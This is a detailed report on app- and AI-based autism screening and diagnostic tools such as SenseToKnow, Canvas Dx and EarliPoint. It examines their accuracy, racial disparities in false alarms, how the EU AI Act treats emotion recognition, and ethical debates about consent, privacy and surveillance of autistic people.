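ASDSpeech estimates how marked autistic traits are in children who already have a diagnosis. Screening comes earlier, when a paediatrician decides which toddlers at a routine check-up should see a specialist. In the United States, parents usually fill in a questionnaire about autistic behaviour, the M-CHAT-R/F, when their child is 18 to 24 months old. If the answers suggest autism, the paediatrician should follow up with an interview, but many don't.

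In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (2023), Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 children in ordinary clinics, in which a screening questionnaire found only 39 per cent of the autistic children but correctly cleared 95 per cent of the others. Perochon's team, most of them at Duke University, developed a tablet app called SenseToKnow that measures the child's behaviour directly.

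### What SenseToKnow measures

The toddler sits on a parent's lap, about 60 centimetres from an iPad, and watches short films while the tablet's camera records. An examiner standing behind the child calls their name three times. The child then plays a bubble-popping game on the screen. The session takes about ten minutes. Software marks 49 points on the child's face in each video frame and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing.

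From this the app calculates 23 numbers. The table groups them and shows how well each group alone separated autistic from neurotypical toddlers.

| Behaviour | What the app calculates | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Head movement | How fast the head moves, how sharply it speeds up, and how unpredictable the movement is | 0.86 |
| Facing forward | Share of the time the child faces the screen with open eyes and a fairly steady head | 0.84 |
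| Gaze | Share of time looking at the side of the screen with a person, how tightly the gaze clusters, and how well it follows a conversation | 0.78 |
| Facial movement | How unpredictable the movements of the eyebrows and mouth are | 0.76 |
| Response to name | Share of calls to which the child turns, and the delay before turning | 0.66 |
| Touch | Bubbles popped per touch, consistency of aim, length of each touch and force | 0.58 |
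| Blinking | Blink rate during social and nonsocial films | Not given |
| All 23 numbers | | 0.90 |

Some of the films show a person on one side of the screen and an object, such as a toy, on the other. A child who watches the person's side for 24 seconds out of 60 scores 40 per cent for social gaze. In another film, two people on opposite sides take turns to speak. The app correlates the side the child is looking at with the side of the speaker, so a child who always looks at the speaker would score close to 1.

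The app analyses facial movement using multiscale entropy, a measure of how poorly recent movement predicts what comes next. It calculates this over very short stretches of time, then longer ones. Varied mouth movements have higher entropy than a steady rhythm of opening and closing. The app does not label expressions as happy or sad, which avoids the problem of inferring a feeling from a face.

### How the app combines the measurements

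The app uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A tree might first check whether the child faced the screen for less than 70 per cent of the time, and then whether the child took more than two seconds to respond to their name. Each path through the tree adds to or subtracts from a score for autism. Training builds the trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers limited each path to three checks to reduce overfitting.

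Toddlers often look away or refuse to play, so some measurements are missing. The researchers gave missing values a special code so that a decision tree could use the absence of a measurement as information. They also trained 1,000 versions of the model on different divisions of the data, and called a child's result conclusive if at least 80 per cent of the versions produced the same classification. An app could use this to flag doubtful results for a doctor.

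The trees can also use combinations of measurements, such as little social gaze with frequent head movement. Combinations accounted for about 35 per cent of the measurements' contribution to the predictions. Still, head movement alone identified as many autistic children as all 23 measurements did. Adding the other measurements mainly reduced false alarms, from about 26 to 19 per cent of neurotypical children.

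### Accuracy at routine check-ups

Perochon and colleagues tested the app on 475 children aged 17 to 36 months at four Duke clinics. Of these, 49 were later diagnosed with autism and 98 with a developmental or language delay but not autism. The researchers classed the other 328 as neurotypical.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic and neurotypical children | 87.8% | 80.8% | 0.90 |
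| Autistic and all other children | 81.6% | 80.5% | 0.86 |
| Autistic children and those with other delays | 80% | 75% | 0.83 |

The paper's summary gives the first row, but the second is closer to what a paediatrician needs, because children with delays come to check-ups too. It compares autistic children with all the others. The app found 40 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged 83 of the other 426. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity among these same children, which tends to make both look slightly better than they would be with new children.

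The study may also have missed some autistic children, because the researchers offered a full assessment only to those who had a positive questionnaire or whose parents or doctor had concerns. For the rest, they checked health records up to the age of four. If nobody had noticed a child's autism by then, the study would count that child as neurotypical and record a false alarm if the app flagged them.

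The autistic children were also about four months older on average than the neurotypical ones, so a model could have used signs of age. The age difference probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the AUC was at least 0.89 within each of three narrower age bands.

The app correctly identified all nine autistic children whom the questionnaire had missed. When the researchers added the questionnaire score to the model, sensitivity rose to 91.8 per cent and specificity to 92.1 per cent. But children normally needed a negative questionnaire to be classed as neurotypical, and only two of the 328 neurotypical children had a positive one. The score was therefore partly built into the classification the model was trying to predict, and the improvement would probably be smaller if every child had received a full assessment.

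The app's sensitivity was similar across racial and ethnic groups, and it found 10 of the 11 Black autistic children. But it wrongly flagged 13 of the 28 Black neurotypical children, a specificity of 53.6 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for White children. Although the group was small, the true specificity for Black children is unlikely to be above about 70 per cent. However, in Duke University's *Closing the Gap in Autism Screening and Care Through Interdisciplinary Innovation*, the psychologist Geraldine Dawson, one of the app's developers, says that its accuracy did not differ between racial and ethnic groups.

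### What a positive result means

Perochon and colleagues compare the app's positive predictive value, 40.6 per cent, with 14.6 per cent for the questionnaire in the study of 25,000 children. This comparison is misleading because the app's figure leaves out children with other delays, so 49 of the 377 children it is based on (13 per cent) were autistic, a far higher share than in an ordinary clinic. The paper also reports that the app's value falls to 8.8 per cent when adjusted to a population in which 2 per cent of children are autistic.

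With p as the share of children who are autistic, the formula is:

Positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The next table applies it to two groups of 1,000 children, using the sensitivity of 81.6 per cent and specificity of 80.5 per cent. The first group could be toddlers at routine check-ups, and the second could be children whose parents or doctors already have concerns.

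| | 3% autistic | 20% autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 30 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 24 | 163 |
| Missed | 6 | 37 |
| Non-autistic children | 970 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 189 | 156 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 51% |
| Share of cleared children who are not autistic | 99% | 95% |

The number of false alarms is similar in both groups, but the first group has about 32 non-autistic children for every autistic child, while the second has four for every autistic child. The app is about 4.2 times as likely to flag an autistic child as a non-autistic one (81.6 / 19.5), so most of the children it flags in the first group are not autistic.

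The positive predictive value of 51 per cent is probably too high, because many non-autistic children in the second group would have other delays, and the app distinguished these children from autistic ones less well. Using the figures for that comparison lowers the value to about 44 per cent.

If 30 of 1,000 children (3 per cent) were autistic and the questionnaire performed as it did in the large study, it would find about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 49 other children. The app would find 12 more autistic children but raise about 140 more false alarms. A clinic with a year-long waiting list for specialists might reasonably choose a stricter cut-off. But some of the wrongly flagged children would have other delays and could still benefit from a referral.

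### The app at home and with older children

In *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* (Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues, 2024), parents ran a screening app at home on their own iPhone or iPad. Of 620 children aged 16 to 40 months, 188 were later diagnosed with autism. Sensitivity was 83.0 per cent and specificity was 93.3 per cent, with similar accuracy on phones and tablets. These results are encouraging because lighting, noise and the child's position vary much more at home than in a clinic.

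The reported positive predictive value of 84.3 per cent again reflects the sample, in which 30 per cent of children were autistic. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 76 per cent in a group with 20 per cent autistic children and 28 per cent in a group with 3 per cent. That 28 per cent is still more than twice the corresponding figure for the clinic version, because the false alarm rate fell from 19.5 to 6.7 per cent.

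ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *SenseToKnow Autism Screening Device Validation Study* describes a stricter trial, listed as still enrolling, with 150 autistic and 200 non-autistic children aged 16 to 36 months. Parents run the app, and according to Duke University, every child then has a full diagnostic assessment, which removes the main weakness of the 2023 study. Duke plans to submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA clears the app, doctors would prescribe it and explain the result to parents.

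Some specialists have asked whether the app detects autism or developmental differences in general. In *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) examined this in 183 children aged 3 to 8: 53 with autism, 48 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 41 with both and 41 with neither. After adjustment for age, autism was linked to 21 of the 23 measurements and ADHD to none.

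This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the app detects more than restlessness. The researchers did not adjust for the children's developmental level. On a scale where 100 is average for a child's age, the autistic children without ADHD averaged 83 and the children with only ADHD averaged 108, so some of the differences attributed to autism may reflect slower development instead. The study also compared group averages and did not test whether the app could classify individual children.

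Ninety-four of the children used the app at least twice, typically a week apart. The intraclass correlation between repeat measurements was 0.78 for the unpredictability of head movement during social films, but only 0.43 for social gaze and 0.28 for the delay in responding to a name. Social gaze and the response delay were among the three most influential measurements in the toddler model. If they are equally unstable in toddlers, a child near the cut-off could easily get a different result a week later.

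Response to name may also change with age. Autistic toddlers typically respond to their name less often than other toddlers, but in the regression results for the older children, autistic children responded about 16 percentage points more often. A model trained on toddlers could therefore misinterpret a six-year-old's response.

### Canvas Dx: questionnaires and human video raters

The FDA has authorised two devices that help clinicians diagnose autism, Canvas Dx and EarliPoint. Unlike SenseToKnow, both are meant for children about whom someone already has concerns. The labels of such devices must say they are not for use as a stand-alone diagnosis, according to FDA documents republished by the consultancy Innolitics.

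Canvas Dx comes from Cognoa, the company that holds the licence for Superpower Glass. It is for children aged 18 to 72 months and has three inputs:

- A parent or other caregiver answers a questionnaire, which takes about five minutes.
- The caregiver uploads two short home videos. Trained analysts watch them and answer a questionnaire about the child's behaviour.
- A doctor or other clinician answers a third questionnaire, which takes about ten minutes.

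According to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, gradient-boosted decision trees then combine the answers. SenseToKnow uses the same kind of model, but its software measures the child's behaviour directly, whereas Canvas Dx relies on people for all the observations.

The device gives a positive, negative or indeterminate result. The result is indeterminate if the answers do not allow a confident prediction. Many results are indeterminate, so the device's accuracy figures cover only some of the children tested.

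| Study | Children | Autistic | No result | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before authorisation | 425 | 29% | 68% | 80.8% | 98.3% |
| First prescriptions after authorisation | 254 | 55% | 37% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| Specialist clinic in Washington, DC | 28 | 68% | 21% | 94.1% | 80.0% |

The trial figures come from Innolitics' summary of the FDA documents. Among the 135 children who got a result, sensitivity was 98.4 per cent (63 of 64 autistic children) and specificity was 78.9 per cent (56 of 71 non-autistic children). Across the whole trial, however, only about half of the approximately 123 autistic children got a correct positive result, and fewer than one in five of the non-autistic children got a correct negative one. Children who got no result still needed an ordinary assessment, as did the few who got a wrong one.

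An indeterminate result is better than a guess, provided clinicians don't read too much into it. Canvas Dx now labels indeterminate results as low, moderate or high. In the data the developers used to set these levels, 5, 25 and 35 per cent of the children, respectively, were autistic. Even among children with a "high" indeterminate result, most were not autistic.

*An analysis of the real world performance* covers the first 254 prescriptions. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised products, describes the results as improved performance, but the larger share of autistic children could alone explain the higher positive predictive value. In the trial, about 51 per cent of autistic children and 5 per cent of the others got a positive result. At those rates, there would be about 71 correct positives and 6 wrong ones among the 139 autistic and 115 other children in the later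 group, a positive predictive value of 93 per cent. The device did give results to many more children, which is a practical gain.

The clinic study, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026), is too small to measure accuracy precisely. Only five non-autistic children got a result, and four of the five results were correct, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for specificity runs from 38 to 96 per cent. Of all 28 children, including the six without a result, 20 got a correct one. Specialists made the final diagnoses, and clinicians at the same clinic filled in one of the device's questionnaires. If the same person did both, the device's result would partly depend on the judgement of the person who made the diagnosis.

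Canvas Dx first received FDA authorisation in 2021. FDA (2025) cleared a further submission on 11 April 2025 after finding the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This is the usual test for this type of clearance and does not mean that children who use the device do better later.

### EarliPoint: where a child looks

EarliPoint uses an eye tracker to record a child's gaze during videos of people interacting. Software compares where the child looks from moment to moment with where other children would be expected to look in the same scenes. For example, if one child in a video snatches a toy and most viewers look at the other child's face, a viewer who looks at the wall has missed a social event. A single glance is weak evidence, so the software combines many. SenseToKnow's main gaze measure is coarser, because it depends mostly on which side of the screen the child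 is watching.

*Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* tested this approach in two studies with 1,089 children in total. Sensitivity was 81.9 per cent in the first study and 80.6 per cent in the second, and specificity was 89.9 and 82.3 per cent. The gaze measurements accounted for 68.6 per cent of the variation in ADOS-2 totals. If that figure covers both autistic and non-autistic children, the difference between the two groups probably explains much of it.

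Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023) then compared the device with expert diagnosis in 475 children aged 16 to 30 months. Specificity was 80.7 per cent, but sensitivity was 71.0 per cent, so the device missed 29 per cent of the autistic children. If 20 per cent of the children in a group were autistic, a positive result would be correct about 48 per cent of the time. A negative result would lower the probability of autism from 20 to about 8 per cent, which is too high to rule out autism in a child whose parents are worried.

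Other eye-tracking tests trade sensitivity for specificity. Perochon and colleagues describe one, tested on 1,863 children, that had a specificity of 98 per cent but a sensitivity of 17 per cent. Its developers concluded that it detects a subtype of autism. A positive result on such a test is informative, but most autistic children would test negative.

EarliPoint also gives three scores that stand in for established measures of a child's development, according to Innolitics. The FDA database lists EarliPoint's latest clearance on 5 March 2026. In July, EarliPoint Health (2026) announced a partnership with the company Autism Testing 4 Kids to offer evaluations across the United States.

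### Facial emotion in home videos

None of these devices depends on software that labels a child's emotions. Rasool and Washington (2026) tested how well such software helps identify autistic children, using 100 good-quality home videos from GuessWhat?, a therapeutic game app. Half of the videos were of autistic children. A neural network assigned the face in each selected frame to one of seven emotion classes, and a second model used the results to classify the child as autistic or neurotypical.

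With automatic features alone, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The researchers then had trained online workers label any frame for which the network could not make a prediction or its confidence fell below a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the workers labelled 597 of 1,000 frames. Average sensitivity rose from 51 per cent at the lowest threshold to 66 per cent, and the AUC of the combined model was 0.76.

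The combined model therefore relied on people for most of its frames. Its success doesn't show that the workers recognised the children's feelings, because the second model was trained to predict a diagnosis. An expression that workers consistently misread in autistic children could improve its predictions as much as one they read correctly.

The sample was also small. If each video shows a different child, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 0.43 to 0.65 for the automatic model and 0.67 to 0.85 for the combined one. The researchers tried nine thresholds, and performance did not rise steadily with the threshold, so the best result may be partly luck. Rasool and Washington call their findings exploratory and say the results do not establish that the human labels caused the improvement or that the system is fit for diagnosis. Blurred or badly lit videos, which parents often take,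 could produce worse results.

Human labelling also limits how many children such a system can screen. At roughly six frames per child, screening 100,000 toddlers would require about 600,000 human labels, and more if several people had to agree on each one.

Newer AI models might eventually take over some of this work, but the evidence is weak. Luo and colleagues, whose review covers research up to May 2026, rate eye tracking as emerging and video analysis of movement as preliminary. Most of the video studies tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data, and some may have used the same children for training and testing. They describe the newest model designs as research opportunities, not clinically validated screening tools. In the test by Prescott and colleagues, language models that scored unusual speech from transcripts did only slightly better than guessing.

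## European law and the ethics of automated assessment

The FDA assessed whether Canvas Dx and EarliPoint could help clinicians diagnose autism. The European Union's AI Act also regulates where and on whom people may use such software, and has special rules for software that infers emotions.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), such data can come from the face, voice, gestures, gait, eye movements, heartbeat or typing. The data do not have to identify anyone, although the EU's general data protection law does require this of biometric data. The 88 eGeMAPS features of a child's voice could therefore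 be biometric data under the AI Act even if they could not be used to identify the child. Software that infers a mood only from written text does not meet the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system.

Under the Act, inferring from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the smile alone does not. The Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the scope as "not entirely straightforward", and it is especially unclear for people who speak little. The ReCANVo label "dysregulated", for example, covers distress, discomfort, boredom and overstimulation. Software trained on that label would mix emotions with physical states.

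### The ban and its exception

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban applies to companies that sell systems for this purpose and to organisations that use them, and it also protects job and student applicants. Lawmakers' main reasons were that employees and students have little power to refuse, and that the scientific basis is doubtful because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even from one moment to the next.

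The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission interprets narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff or students remain banned. Safety means protecting life and health, not property. An employer or school must have an explicit need, must check whether something less intrusive would work, and may not use the data for anything else.

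The guidelines list detecting autism as a possible medical use of emotion recognition. More importantly in practice, the European Commission states that emotion recognition may assist autistic employees or students, and that this falls within the medical exception. A footnote adds that such systems could help people understand the emotions of colleagues, which describes a tool like Superpower Glass. The guidelines do not discuss software that reads an autistic pupil's own emotions for a teacher.

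The guidelines also leave open whether an assistive tool needs a CE mark as a medical device. The passage on therapeutic use suggests that it does, but the autism example doesn't mention one. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

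European law usually allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as "high-risk", so it must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. An organisation that uses such a system must also tell people that it is analysing their emotions, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains.

The ban has applied since February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also gave some providers of generative AI four extra months to label AI output, but it did not delay the duty to inform people about emotion recognition.

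| Date | Rule that applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people exposed to permitted emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

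If a system is already on sale when the high-risk requirements begin, the European Parliament and Council also allow the company to keep selling the same model without meeting them, provided its design does not change significantly. Emotion-reading glasses first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

### Three examples

In the table, "mostly settled" means that the Act or the Commission's guidance gives a fairly clear answer. A court could still disagree.

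| Example | Mostly settled | Arguable |
|---|---|---|
| School dashboard that infers autistic pupils' engagement from their faces or voices | Banned | Whether a school could use software that records only behaviour, or a distress alarm |
| Clinic software that estimates autistic traits from speech | Not banned | Which high-risk category it belongs to, and from which date |
| Emotion-reading glasses used at home | Not banned, but high-risk | Whether a child could also wear them at school |

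The European Commission lists using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a banned practice. It also states that assessing wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with learning is not a medical use. The same applies to a school dashboard for autistic pupils, because telling a teacher which pupils seem bored is not treatment.

A school could probably use software that recorded only where a pupil looked or how quickly the pupil answered. Jain and colleagues defined engagement mainly through such behaviour. If the software also labelled looking away as boredom, it would be inferring an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes it as unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function. The Commission's examples suggest that it does, since they treat exam software that tracks students'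 eyes as legal unless it also detects anxiety.

A wristband that warned staff when a pupil was about to self-injure would be a harder case. Its developer could argue that it predicts behaviour and infers no emotion. If that argument failed, the school could rely on the safety exception for a pupil who often self-injures. The school would have to show that the device was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult if most of its alarms were false.

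A clinical speech assessment program like ASDSpeech estimates autistic traits, not emotions. The European Commission states that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, and the same reasoning should apply to a developmental condition. Even if the program did infer emotions, the ban would not stop a doctor from using it to examine a patient.

ASDSpeech could still be high-risk for another reason. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treat systems as high-risk if they categorise people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, these characteristics include health data, and the draft gives the example of a system that infers such data from patients' gait. Inferring autism from a voice looks similar. But ASDSpeech produces a score, so its developers could argue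 that it does not categorise children.

The software may also be high-risk as a medical device if an outside body has to assess it before sale. It could then belong to two groups with different starting dates, December 2027 and August 2028. The July 2026 amendment specifies which assessment procedure such a product must follow, but its explanation of the dates does not cover products that fall into both groups. A cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date.

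The ban does not apply to the glasses at home, because a family home is not normally a workplace or school. From December 2027, the manufacturer would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft also treats smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate as high-risk. A parent who uses the glasses privately has no duty under the Act to inform visitors, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use by individuals.

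A visiting therapist complicates the example, because the home is then the therapist's workplace and the glasses read the therapist's face. The European Commission accepts that some systems will incidentally analyse employees, provided that analysing them is not the system's main purpose and nobody uses the results against them. At school, the guidelines' autism example suggests that the glasses would be allowed, but the passage on CE marks suggests this only if they are a certified medical device. The glasses would also analyse classmates who get no benefit from them.

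### Who can agree and who can refuse

Even where the law permits it, researchers and companies still have to justify recording people who may be unable to give informed consent. Parents normally decide for young children, who can only cooperate or resist. Some children in the robot and aggression studies refused to wear the wristband or were unable to. Such a refusal becomes a missing value in the dataset. SenseToKnow can use a missing measurement as information, so a toddler's refusal to play may affect whether the app flags the child as autistic.

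Requiring informed consent from every participant would exclude toddlers and some minimally speaking people from research that could help them. Parents already make other decisions for their children, such as whether they have hearing tests and vaccinations. A workable compromise is to require a parent's permission and also treat pushing a device away as a refusal, at least when the recording is not medically necessary. People who speak few words may understand more than they can say, so researchers should explain the recording using pictures, typing or another method the person uses before relying on a guardian's decision.

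Publishing the recordings is harder to justify. A guardian may agree to one study without being able to foresee what others will do with a public dataset ten years later. If the child objects as an adult, nobody can recall every copy. The photographs that Kaggle deleted are still circulating for this reason.

### Recordings that cannot be made anonymous

Researchers can replace a child's name with a number, but people who know the child may still recognise the voice or face. ReCANVo covers only eight people and gives their ages and diagnoses. In a group that small, an acquaintance may be able to identify someone from the description alone, without hearing a recording.

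Teams in the VoicePrivacy Challenge try to disguise a speaker's identity while keeping the emotion audible. This is difficult for autism research because many of the models measure pitch, rhythm and voice quality, which also help to identify a speaker. A disguise strong enough to protect a child might remove the differences that researchers want to study. Researchers could delete the recordings and keep only the acoustic features, but then nobody could check the sound for problems. Bone and colleagues noticed the echo in the French recordings because they could listen to them.

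Consumer products have more options. For example, glasses could analyse each video frame on the family's own phone and delete it immediately, which would greatly reduce the risk of a leak. Visitors might still object to software analysing their faces.

Privacy can also conflict with fairness. To find out whether a tool works worse for girls or Black children, its developer needs to know which users are girls or Black, and may need their diagnoses as well. The European Parliament and Council now allow developers and users of AI systems to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Those developers and users must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. This seems a reasonable balance, since without the data a developer could not discover that its product fails one group.

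### Wrong answers and who is believed

A false negative can delay support for years, especially if parents take it as proof that they were worrying about nothing. A false positive can frighten a family and take up a specialist appointment that another child needs. But current practice also produces both errors, and the usual screening questionnaire can miss most autistic children. A new tool should therefore be judged against what a child would otherwise get, which may be a hurried questionnaire or no assessment at all.

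Keyes (2020), in *Automating autism*, raises a different objection, which would remain even if the tools were accurate. Keyes, who is autistic, analysed how autistic people's ability to know and communicate things is described in 82 papers on automated autism diagnosis and in publicity and press coverage of Daivergent, a company that employs autistic people to label data for AI.

Keyes found that both sets of texts portrayed autistic people as lacking social ability, self-knowledge and control over their own lives. Other people usually spoke for them. One diagnostic app was meant for parents, carers and health professionals but not for autistic people who wanted to assess themselves. Researchers in another project called the parents the "participants", although the data came from autistic people as old as 17.

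The choice of technology can reflect the same attitude. Many diagnostic researchers want to replace interviews, which they consider slow and subjective, with measurements of eyes, movement or voice. Keyes argues that this assumes a diagnosis can't rely on what autistic people deliberately communicate. A clinic may also have to decide whether to trust the software's result or an autistic person who disputes it. If people think autism prevents self-knowledge, they can dismiss the objection as a symptom.

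A person can use an explanation or a complaints procedure only if others take that person seriously. This limits how much people benefit when developers promise, as they often do, that AI will be fair, transparent and accountable. European law will give people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation. That would help an autistic adult find out why a program reached its conclusion, but it doesn't ensure that a doctor will give the adult's own account enough weight.

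Keyes shows that these attitudes appear in the literature but not how common they are. Keyes quotes striking passages but does not count how many of the 82 papers contain them, and the search for papers was not comprehensive. Some of the reliance on parents is unavoidable because a two-year-old cannot describe their own development, though this justification is much weaker for teenagers. Developers could respond to the criticism without abandoning automated measurement, for instance by asking older children and adults for their own account and recording where it differs from the software's output.

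Bennett and Keyes make a related argument in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2019). They accept that treating groups equally is better than doing nothing, but argue that it does not prevent all the harms a technology makes possible. For example, SenseToKnow's developers should try to reduce its high false alarm rate for Black children. If they succeeded, they would still have to decide what happens to children after a positive result, and whether autistic people have any influence over that decision.

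### Non-autistic expression as the norm

A model needs a baseline to compare a person with, often the average non-autistic voice or face. Roderick (2024) argues in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling* that behavioural therapies treat autistic differences as deficits and try to bring people as close to "normal" as possible. Williams (2021) writes in *I, Misfit* that diagnostic measures reinforce stereotypes of autistic people as robotic, with monotonous speech and jerky movements. Pooled studies of pitch do not support the stereotype of monotonous speech.

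Clinicians reply that they can't diagnose a developmental difference without comparing people, and that many families need a diagnosis to get support. Saying that a child's voice is unusual does not imply that anyone should change it. These arguments defend diagnosis well, but they are less convincing when a clinic uses a severity score to judge whether treatment is working. A girl who has learned to hide her autistic behaviour may get a lower score, which the clinic would record as progress even if hiding it exhausted her.

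Continuous monitoring could add to the pressure to mask autistic traits. Pupils who know that a camera is measuring their attention can learn to sit still and look at the teacher, and the dashboard would then show better engagement. But some autistic people rock or flap their hands to cope with a stressful environment, so sitting still could make it harder for them to follow the lesson. Keyes cites research in which hiding such differences was described as "exhausting".

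A tool can push other people, rather than the autistic person, to adapt. If software interpreted a minimally speaking man's sounds for a new nurse, the nurse would be the one learning his way of communicating. The norm would be his own earlier sounds, as interpreted by his family, rather than the speech of an average speaker.

### Support and surveillance

The same sensor can help a person or control them, depending on who sees the results. Suppose a wristband shows a teenager that her heart rate is rising, and she decides whether to leave the room. If it sends the reading to her teacher instead, she may have to explain why she was anxious during a lesson. If the school stores the data for years, they could affect decisions that have nothing to do with her comfort.

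In *Autism and the Making of Emotion AI*, Nagy (2022) argues that developers of facial emotion recognition have repeatedly used autism as a "charismatic use-case" and as a testbed for their technology. Helping a disabled child attracts more sympathy than monitoring employees or customers, but similar software can do all three. In a small example of autism's prominence in this debate, the European Commission's guidelines cite a 2007 article, "Affective Computing and Autism", to support the statement that emotion recognition has benefits in medical care.

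Nagy's history is a reason to examine developers' motives, but it does not show that a particular tool is harmful. A family can benefit from a device even if its manufacturer also hopes to sell it to advertisers. The practical safeguards are to let the person switch the device off, limit who sees the data, and prevent the company from reusing the recordings. A school or clinic should also decide in advance how it will respond to alarms, because if staff only write them down, the device monitors the person without helping them.

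In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between purpose and practice in research on emotion in speech. They randomly sampled 108 of the 959 papers they found in leading journals and conferences, and excluded 20 that were mainly about something else. For each of the remaining 88, they recorded the stated reason for the research and which recordings were used.

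The most common aim was to make computers respond more naturally to people. Sixteen papers mentioned healthcare, almost always mental healthcare, which requires some knowledge of what a person really feels. Yet 11 of the 16 tested their models almost entirely on acted speech. Three used only recordings their teams had made, and two used a dataset of speech under real and simulated stress. About a quarter of all the papers referred only to earlier research and did not say how anyone would use the technology.

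Using the same few collections lets researchers compare their models directly. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the mismatch is dangerous when mistakes can have serious consequences. They cite an analysis of patent applications for emotion recognition at work, many of which treated the software's output as a true reading of a person's inner state. The applicants suggested using it in decisions about hiring, firing and calling the police.

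The audit covered speech research in general, so its figures may not apply to autism research. Some autism projects do better on this test, such as DE-ENIGMA and ReCANVo, whose teams recorded people in the situations they wanted to study, although their labels still reflect observers' impressions. Other work does worse, such as that of Manjula and colleagues, who presented a diagnostic classifier as emotion recognition.

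Wong and colleagues suggest that researchers match their data to their purpose, either by collecting suitable data or by choosing a different purpose. A team with recordings of actors, for example, could study how television portrays emotion. A team building a tool to help autistic people would need recordings of them in the situations where they would use it.

### The case for using these tools

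Many families wait a long time for an assessment, and a child may go without support in the meantime. A phone app could reach families who live far from a specialist or whose doctor does not take their concerns seriously. It could also signal that a child needs help when the parents do not know what to look for.

Screening more children will not by itself shorten a waiting list, because every false alarm adds a child to it. Screening is most likely to help if the health service also hires more specialists, or if the tool allows non-specialist doctors to make some of the diagnoses. Access can also be unequal. An app that needs a recent phone, or a voice model that works in only one language, may mainly help families who already find it easier to get an appointment.

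The ethical case for automated assessment is particularly strong for people who cannot report pain or distress. A new carer has to guess what such a person's sounds mean with or without software, so the tool should be judged against that guess rather than perfect knowledge. Even a modest improvement would be valuable if the response is harmless, such as offering a drink or a quieter room. The case is weaker if staff might restrain the person or change their medication because of an alarm.

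A less intrusive alternative may work just as well. His family could write a page describing his sounds and what usually helps, or record a few examples for the carer. EU law requires schools and employers to consider such alternatives before they use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and care homes would be sensible to do the same.

### What autistic people think

Autistic people's views of these tools differ. Keyes strongly criticises the research on automated diagnosis, while most of the children who tried Superpower Glass at home liked it and wanted to use it elsewhere. But the people who made the glasses were asking the questions, which may have made the children's answers more favourable. A child could also enjoy a game for a few weeks and still object to a school monitoring their face all year.

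Surveys of other groups suggest that good intentions are not enough to win approval. Wong and colleagues cite one in which 49 per cent of people seeking help with their mental health supported software that predicts mental health risks. Other research they cite found that many people regard emotion recognition as an invasion of privacy. Autistic people might be more supportive because others so often misread them, or less supportive because they expect software to misread them too.

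Researchers could find out what autistic people want by interviewing them, including those who communicate by typing or with pictures, before choosing what to build. They would need to ask about specific uses, because the same person may want a wristband that only they can read, accept a speech test at a clinic and refuse to let a school film their face.
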